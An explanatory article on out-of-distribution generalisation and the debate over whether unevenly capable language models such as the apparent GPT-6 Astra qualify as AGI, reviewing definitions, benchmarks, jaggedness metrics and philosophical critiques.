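# Out-of-distribution generalisation and whether an uneven AI system can count as AGI

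## What general intelligence, the training distribution and an uneven profile mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability, though definitions differ. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on inputs unlike those a system learned from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do better than most people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others. Researchers disagree about whether such an uneven system can count as AGI, and about how much weight to give its performance on unfamiliar inputs when deciding.

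GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a clear case. Quanta Magazine reported that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by the model, including solutions to three problems of Paul Erdős. Another was the first construction of a non-sofic group (roughly, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate), which Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, ranked among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. The proofs came with certificates in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted the day after the announcement that none had been peer reviewed. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Medallists criticise the AI companies but accept that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many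 fields.

The same model does badly at judgements that most adults make at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on photographs and video clips, with questions such as whether a car would fit between two parked sedans, or why a man stopped running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra got 53.6% right at its highest reasoning effort, while twenty human annotators got 93.1%. The human score is high partly because the researchers, mostly at the companies Scale AI and Elorian, kept only the 522 questions out of 3,466 on which every reviewer agreed. That filter does not explain why the model got nearly half of the remaining questions wrong.

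Its mathematics is uneven too. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested it on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and it resolved 3% of them. Testing on a fixed set of problems reveals failures as well as the successes a company would announce. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 solved by the end of October, by people or by machines, so not all of them were out of reach. Newer models are not obviously more even. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi found that the successor model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble telling what its user wanted, though this is one reviewer's impression rather than a measurement.

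### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts, for instance by running a program the model wrote or comparing its answer with a known one. The algorithm then makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Many current models also learn from images.

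The training distribution is the population from which all this material came. It covers the kinds of text and pictures that people put online or that developers bought, plus the kinds of task that developers chose for reinforcement learning. Some kinds of example are much rarer in it than others. For instance, Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) points out that photographs of clocks on the internet tend to show the same few times, especially ten past ten. It also cites an experiment in which models misread clocks mainly when the dial or hands had an unusual design.

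### Distribution shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. Training supplies pairs drawn from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, and a test supplies pairs drawn from $P_{\text{test}}(x, y)$. Where the two are the same, and the training examples are plentiful enough, statistical theory gives good reason to expect similar accuracy on both. Distribution shift is the case where they differ. Since

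$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

they can differ in two ways. The inputs may change while the right answer to each input stays put, so that $P(x)$ moves and $P(y \mid x)$ does not; statisticians call this covariate shift. Or the right answer to a given input may itself change, which moves $P(y \mid x)$ and often goes by the name of concept shift.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the clocks in a set of training photographs show ten past ten, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 719 minutes of the dial. One rule always answers "ten past ten", and another reads the hands. The two rules can be compared under two separate changes. In the first, the inputs change so that every time is equally common. In the second, the photographs stay the same, but every clock is running an hour slow, with nothing in the picture to show it, and the rules must give the real time.

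| Rule | Training photographs | Inputs changed | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "ten past ten" | 95% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Read the hands | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The two rules perform nearly equally well on the training photographs. Changing the inputs exposes the difference between them, which is why people test a model on unfamiliar inputs to find out what it has learned. Both rules fail when the correct answers change, and a person would too.

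For language models, distinguishing a change in the input from a change in the correct answer takes some care, because $x$ is everything in the prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that the clock runs slow, the input has changed and a competent reader can allow for it. The answer alone changes only when nothing in the prompt indicates the change, as when a country elects a new president after the training data ends. Failure in that case is a sign of outdated information and only weak evidence about intelligence.

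Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, deliberately produced a covariate shift. He trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The training data was a million "sentences", each made up of sixteen symbols for a random starting board followed by the moves of a solution. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them its moves exactly matched those of the algorithm behind its training data. Memorisation cannot explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it assigned its early mistakes a probability above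 97%.

The puzzle's rules stayed the same and only the boards differed. Arrangements within 20 moves of the solution make up about one in three million, so the training set most likely contained none as a starting board. The failure is still odd, because every training solution ends with the slide that finishes the puzzle. The model was therefore trained on the last move a million times, but probably never with a nearly finished board written out as the opening sixteen symbols. The result shows that a model can score near-perfectly on new items and still fail completely on easier ones. However, this was a toy model trained on one narrow source, and how far the lesson carries over to models with vastly broader training is an open question.

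Weak spots can also shrink quickly. When a clock-reading test called ClockBench appeared in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of its dials correctly. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score a year later was 66.7%, against 89.1% for a human group of only five people. The rise could come from more clocks in the training data or from a better grasp of how clocks work, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

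### A ladder of novelty

"Out of distribution" sounds like a yes-or-no property, and for practical purposes it is a matter of degree. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, argues that much of the quarrelling over whether models generalise comes from people using one word for different distances between training and test. A rough ladder keeps those distances apart:

1. **New items of a known type.** The item itself is absent from the training data, but many others like it are present. Bhatia's 3,000 random boards belong here, and so does most of what classical learning theory covers.
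2. **Altered wording or numbers.** Someone takes a familiar problem and changes the names, the quantities or the phrasing, while the method of solution stays the same. A misspelled question is a mild instance, and shash42 observes that current models cope with those.
3. **New combinations of known skills.** Training covered each skill but not this pairing, such as reading a station clock in a photograph and then working out from a timetable which train has just left. In coding, by shash42's account, models often do manage requests that combine things they have seen.
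4. **Tasks that need a new strategy.** No method in the training data solves the problem, and neither does a simple chain of such methods.
5. **Unfamiliar environments with no instructions.** The system has to discover what its actions do, and even what counts as success. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the non-profit ARC Prize, players must work out each game's mechanics for themselves; ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how that model turned such mechanics into working models of the game.

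The boundaries between the rungs are unclear, especially between the third and the fourth. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof, earlier than Astra's ten, that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians could disagree about whether that was a new strategy or a new combination of known tools.

A test's rung also depends on the model's training data, so the same test can sit high on the ladder for one model and low for another. The ladder does not rank tasks by difficulty. A board one slide from completion is the same type of task as any other 15 puzzle and far easier than most, but Bhatia's model failed on it because its training had included hardly any similar boards.

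### Where "AGI" and "jagged" come from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any activity that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book he edited with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel and Pennachin's account of AGI requires some self-understanding and autonomy, success on varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

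Definitions of AGI differed in emphasis from the start. Gubrud's is mostly about what a system can replace, while Goertzel and Pennachin's includes learning something new.

The term AGI caught on as a protest among researchers who thought projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field to single tasks, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She says that once it was clear machines would keep struggling to handle physical objects, common definitions dropped the physical world and covered only cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Many people have since used the term to imply superhuman ability as well. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions,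 so a pocket calculator can be superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

The term "jagged" is much newer. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who studied how AI affected knowledge workers' productivity and found that the tasks the AI could and could not do did not divide according to how hard they seemed to people. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" a year later. Karpathy contrasted it with human intelligence, writing that many human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

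People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Psychologists disagree about why. Many attribute this correlation to a single underlying factor, called $g$, while critics such as Gary Lupyan hold that the tests capture the priorities of a particular culture. Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, natural or artificial, because abilities can work against each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Whatever its cause, the correlation justifies inferring a person's other abilities from one good result. Nobody has a comparable justification for doing this with a language model, so Mitchell warns against interpreting a model's exam score as one would a person's.

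People are uneven too, then, and Morris and colleagues build that into their definition. A model counts as jagged only so far as its strengths and weaknesses depart from the typical human pattern. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. The standard deviation of such scores across tasks serves as an index of jaggedness, so a model that exceeded the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task would score zero. The index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, whose visual puzzle score rose more than its mathematics score. Two tasks are far too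 few to support a conclusion, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

The shape of such a profile depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline in this example consists of experts, and the same model would have a much taller peak in mathematics if the baseline were ordinary adults.

### Three positions

On one view, a system is AGI once it can do a wide enough range of things well enough, whatever gaps remain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that language models met that condition as soon as they acquired language. On a stricter view, a system must reach at least human level in every basic ability because, as Burnell and colleagues argue, a marked weakness in any one of them will probably prevent it from doing some real tasks that most people can do. Others, including the AI researcher François Chollet, equate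 general intelligence with the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, so they would not accept any number of already mastered tasks as proof of it.

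## The view that an uneven system can be AGI

The fullest defence of this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), published in Nature in February. They give their answer in the subtitle, "The evidence is clear". Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, and his three co-authors work on machine learning theory, linguistics, and the philosophy and ethics of data science. The article is a short invited comment, so it moves quickly over points that a longer paper would have to argue for.

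As numbered premises, the strongest version of the case runs roughly like this:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and comparison with clear cases, such as people, settles what is sufficient.
3. A system can have enough breadth and depth even if it lacks some abilities that people have and makes some errors that people would not.
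4. Good performance on many demanding tasks is evidence of general intelligence, in a machine as much as in a person.
5. Current language models perform about as well, and across about as many fields, as people do.
6. Nothing else about the models, such as their lack of a body, outweighs that evidence.
7. An artificial system with general intelligence is an AGI.

It follows that some current models are AGI, whatever gaps they have. Critics have attacked every one of these premises, with varying success.

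### People as the standard

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and they set aside the view that nobody does as too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this the important step. The article credits the assumption to Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have made it, since Turing asks in that paper whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026) also question whether humans are truly general, and they call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form.

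This objection is weaker than it first seems because the conclusion is conditional. In Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". If people turn out to have only a collection of specialised skills, the comparison between models and people still stands, and only the word "general" has to be dropped. The premise then becomes a choice to measure models against people.

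### Breadth and depth

The article starts from an informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Feser, 2026, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*). Breadth means ability in several fields, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues offer no formula for how much breadth or depth is enough, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however good its arithmetic is.

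They then reject four conditions that people often place on general intelligence. It does not require perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their own subjects. It does not require universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control eight arms independently and a person cannot, but this does not count against human intelligence. General intelligence also does not require likeness to humans, since the brain is only one possible design, or superintelligence, meaning ability beyond that of people. All four points are plausible, and together they rebut the most common reasons for saying that a flawed model cannot be AGI, but they do not settle how many flaws would be too many.

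Feser, a philosopher, thinks the definition fails regardless of the evidence. He calls it circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that need intelligence. He also calls it too broad, because it covers a good imitation of intelligence as well as the real thing, much as defining gold as a yellowish metal would cover pyrite. He holds that the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics or science follows from that essence but is not part of it.

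The charge of circularity is weak, since Chen and colleagues do not claim to give a strict definition. One reader in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes their statement that they work from actual and hypothetical cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". The complaint about imitation is more serious, but it has little to do with unevenness. Feser holds that algorithms respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. On his view, a machine that matched people at every task, familiar or unfamiliar, would still be simulating intelligence. AGI is usually defined by what a system can do, so Feser is addressing a different question.

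Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the definition for another reason in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by weakening the term. Their historical claim is half right, since it fits Goertzel and Pennachin's account better than Gubrud's earlier one. Breadth and depth are therefore still one reasonable reading of general intelligence among several. Anyone who thinks that coping with novelty is part of the term's meaning will want separate evidence of that ability.

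### Gaps, odd errors and strange intelligence

A person who can do research-level mathematics can normally also tell whether a car will fit into a parking space. GPT-6 Astra gets many such judgements wrong. The central question for any uneven candidate is whether a mismatch like this disqualifies it as AGI. The Nature article's remarks about perfection and universality are not enough to answer it.

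In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They count it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Because there are a great many of these, and a system can be strong in some and weak in others, intelligence varies along a huge number of dimensions. They call the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". The terms describe similarity to people and don't imply that either pattern is better.

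If intelligence has many dimensions, a mistake that no adult would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, shows only that a system has a blind spot. If intelligence were a single quantity, like height, the same mistake would be good evidence that the system fell far short of any adult. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence.

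The main example given for this view is the image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph with changes too slight for a human to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and had built a "Potemkin village" that works on ordinary pictures and fails on improbable ones. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. On that reading, the program has a working method of recognising objects, but it fails in different places from people because its method is different.

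Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that surprising errors do not *on their own* show that a system lacks general intelligence. The argument is sound, but narrower than it might seem. By their definition, a system that fails in more kinds of environment is less general, so the range of its errors matters much more than how strange they look. A few embarrassing screenshots therefore prove very little, but hundreds of failures on a broad sample of everyday judgements do count against a system's generality.

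Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to high scores. Some language models do better than the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Mitchell, warn against inferring a machine's other abilities from such a score. Bhatia's puzzle-solving model, with its near-perfect score on random boards, is an extreme case. An olympiad medal is likewise evidence about olympiad problems, and any claim to general intelligence has to rest on results from many kinds of task.

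Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not conclude that current models are AGI. They describe chatbots as more general than narrow AI but arguably still considerably narrower than people. They also argue that any threshold would be arbitrary, because the many equally plausible ways to list and weight the goals and environments give very different results. They would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their paper therefore supports the premise that gaps and odd errors need not disqualify a system, but it does not support the conclusion that any system is AGI.

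Chen and colleagues can reply that a concept does not need an exact boundary. Nobody knows how many grains of sand make a heap, but a truckload is clearly a heap. However, piles of sand can be ordered by size, so every doubtful pile lies between two clear cases. An uneven model cannot be placed between a calculator and a person like this, because it is like a person in the range of subjects it can discuss, better than nearly everyone at some mathematics, and well below most adults at some judgements about everyday scenes. The appeal to clear cases does not settle which of these comparisons should count most.

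### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

People judge each other's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which an observer gathers evidence and accepts the hypothesis that best explains it. The evidence accumulates across many tests, and no single test is decisive.

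Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raises an old counterexample at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible typed conversation, would behave just like an intelligent person but have no intelligence at all. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says his point is conceptual, that intelligence cannot simply consist in behaviour. He seems to be right. But Chen and colleagues need behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, and an impossible table is a bad explanation of what real models do.

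Maudlin's stronger objection is that an observer should take into account everything known about how a performance came about. A student's good answers count for less once the examiner learns that the student had a phone. A language model's training text may include the test questions or very similar ones, so the same answer can be weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. This is a reason to amend the premise that behaviour counts equally in both, and it makes problems that are new to the model especially important.

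Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects to treating people and models as black boxes and comparing their outputs. He argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of our concept of intelligence, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, which he describes as the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its cognitive behaviour.

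No machine could meet this standard. Every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism, so fully understanding the mechanism would always rule out intelligence. The standard would also exclude an alien visitor once biologists understood its nervous system. Knowing how developers trained a network is also different from knowing what the trained network does. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, says that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci is right that the cases are not symmetrical, but the difference affects how much to trust the evidence from behaviour, not whether behaviour is relevant.

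Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that being a mind depends on how something works, whatever it is made of. Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw their objection from psychology instead. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, but which did not show that the birds could reason flexibly. They also cite a study by Loru and colleagues (2025) in which humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models tended to give firm ratings anyway. This difference is real, but it is a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by looking at more than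 the final rating. It therefore supports collecting richer behavioural evidence, which Chen and colleagues could accept.

### What the models had done

The Nature article sorts its evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last.

| Tier | What it asks for | Do current models meet it, according to the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
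| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few humans meet it |

On the lowest tier, Johnson mentions a test at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognised the actual humans. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that much weaker programs have also fooled judges, including Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that relied on conversational tricks and inexpert evaluators. People can fail this kind of test more often than a chatbot does, so it clearly measures something other than general ability.

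The argument depends mostly on the expert tier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks (standard test sets) or close imitations of them, and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only modestly. They add that language models have had modest economic effects, citing an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The point about training is serious. The economic figure is weak evidence either way, because productivity also depends on how fast firms reorganise and what the software costs.

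The "stochastic parrot" objection underlies this dispute. This is the objection that a language model only recombines patterns from its training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Olympiad results partly answer it, because the organisers set new problems each year and a model cannot simply retrieve the solutions. But the new problems are similar in kind to thousands of older ones, so a good score shows only that a model can generalise a fairly short distance from those.

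Some critics put the objection in terms of interpolation, which means filling in between known examples, and extrapolation, which means going beyond them. One contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion believes that language models can only interpolate, though he adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply to such models. A small calculation shows why. Take 99 training examples and one new example from the same source. If each example is a single number, the new one falls outside the range of the others 2% of the time. If each example consists of 1,000 independent numbers, the chance that every one of them falls inside its range is

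$$0.98^{1000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Real text is not made of independent numbers, so the figure only illustrates the effect. But nearly everything a large network does with a new input is extrapolation by this geometrical standard, including routine tasks, so the label is a poor measure of how novel a problem is.

The premise about performance is therefore the least secure of the seven, and conceptual argument cannot settle it. The case that models have depth in mathematics is stronger than it was in February, when Quattrociocchi and colleagues could dismiss the models' solutions to Erdős problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques. GPT-6 Astra's August results are harder to dismiss. The case that models have breadth depends on how well they handle altered versions of familiar problems and unfamiliar environments.

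### What the models lack

Chen and colleagues also consider several things that people have and language models seem to lack, including a body. They reply that people would credit intelligence to a disembodied alien who communicated by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that their article defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do and then accuses critics of bias for including tasks that involve movement. Chen and colleagues could reply that the word "cognitive" excludes those tasks, but they would then be assuming that skilled movement is not cognition.

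Another is independent action. Language models mostly wait for someone to give them a task. The article compares them to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately whenever asked, and claims that such an oracle would be intelligent even if it never started anything itself. Will Conner finds this argument too hasty, and suggests that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals when a situation changes, and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example shows that answering questions is separate from having goals of one's own, but not that a system could handle a long, changing task without adjusting its aims along the way.

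Critics also say the models have no world model, meaning an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a world model can give good predictions in some situations and bad ones in others.

Defenders of this view compare language models' factual errors, known as hallucinations, to human false memories, which people often assert confidently. Contributors to Daily Nous reply that the two kinds of error are different. A professor of philosophy can usually say roughly where her knowledge ends, and one contributor doubts that a language model can do this. The comparison with human memory shows that errors are compatible with intelligence, but it leaves open whether this kind of error makes a model's competence too unreliable to count as depth.

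Another objection is that a child can pick up a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of data. The article replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if both players then took up a game neither had seen, the fast learner would be more likely to play it well, and general intelligence is supposed to help with new games. This is the article's weakest reply because it treats general intelligence as a collection of skills already acquired, a view that the critics most concerned with novelty reject.

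### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher Magnus (2026) objects to the last premise, even though it looks like a matter of definition. He accepts that AI can do many of the clever things humans do and is no longer limited to one kind of problem. But he thinks the article moves without justification from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and that brings to mind science-fiction robots. He also regards human-level intelligence as a grab bag of related abilities, so he answers the article's title question yes in one sense and no in another.

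Chen and colleagues separate general intelligence from superintelligence, so the shift in meaning does not make their argument invalid, but it can mislead in another way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that apes presumably have general intelligence. They quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who counts many beings as general intelligences because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Schneider reserves "strict AGI" for systems whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A model could easily be general in the sense that includes apes and fall well short of strict AGI. The premise holds only if "general intelligence" means the roughly human-level kind throughout, so the argument still depends on the evidence about performance.

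### Milder claims, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made a more modest case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They argued that the chatbots of the time, for all their flaws, had already achieved the most important part of AGI, which was generality. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and awkward by later standards but was still a general-purpose machine. This argument does not claim that the models had reached expert level, and it sets a lower bar than the human-level ability that most definitions of AGI include.

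Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about the use of AI at work, was more cautious in April 2025. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), he says he does not know whether the models o3 and Gemini 2.5 are AGI, because the term is hard to define. He proposes calling them "Jagged AGI", since they were superhuman in enough areas to change things in practice but unreliable enough that users often needed human expertise to find out where they worked. Unlike calculators, he argues, they could do many intellectual tasks, including some they had not been specifically trained to do. Mollick uses the label to describe this uneven profile and its practical consequences, and does not present it as a threshold that a system has passed.

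Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was less careful when he announced in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026) contrasted this claim with recent research papers that reached the opposite conclusion, in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Huang's standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. One lucrative app is a single kind of success, so by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reasoning it would be weak evidence of general ability.

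In April, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were going to lead to AGI. R&D World quotes him as putting progress at "70 to 80% there" and as expecting AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be jagged but would have a floor, meaning that the AI could do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. This is a demanding version of the view because it limits how weak the system can be at some tasks, however strong it is at others. In principle, people could also test it.

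Brockman had stopped giving a percentage by the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported the claim without qualification, but his words at the press briefing were less definite. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks the term has become marketing.

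A formal declaration of AGI would once have had financial consequences. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* explains that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, until the companies removed that condition in April 2026. At the briefing, Brockman added that he personally thought "we're there". OpenAI's charter still defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, and the launch materials did not show that Astra met that definition. They also left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations. The published case for an "AGI era" therefore relied mainly on mathematics, security exercises and puzzles, though the omission does not show that Astra would have done badly on GDPval.

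## The view that AGI needs human level in every basic ability

Brockman's floor is a minimum level of performance on tasks. A stricter view requires a system to reach human level in every ability that tasks draw on, such as memory, perception and reasoning, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed version, which gives each AI system a score out of 100. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring ten abilities against a large human sample.

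### Why one gap could matter so much

Most real tasks need several abilities at once. Following a film takes sight, hearing and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Someone who lacks one of these misses much of the film, however strong the others are. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom co-wrote the Hendrycks paper, write in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that a full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

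A simple model gives an idea of the scale. Suppose there are $n$ basic abilities, every task needs exactly $k$ of them, and all combinations are equally common. The share of tasks that need one particular ability is

$$\binom{n-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

If there are ten basic abilities and each task needs three of them, a system that lacks one ability fails 30% of tasks. If each task needs five, it fails half. Improving the other nine abilities changes neither figure. In practice, some abilities matter to nearly every task and others to very few, and a weak ability may slow a task down without blocking it. The system may also be able to work around a missing ability.

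The second half of the argument is that a workaround can hide a gap in ability without closing it. A system may use a strong ability to pass a test meant for a weak one, then fail when the work gets longer or messier. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they have led people to overestimate how general current models are.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of one well-educated adult, not everyone's combined expertise. The definition excludes physical skills. It also excludes economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

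The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that has shaped most major clinical intelligence tests since about 2000. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that uses many people's test scores to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Psychologists interpret each group as measuring an ability. The theory arranges these abilities in levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom.

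The definition adapts the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to essays and long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
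| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
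| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
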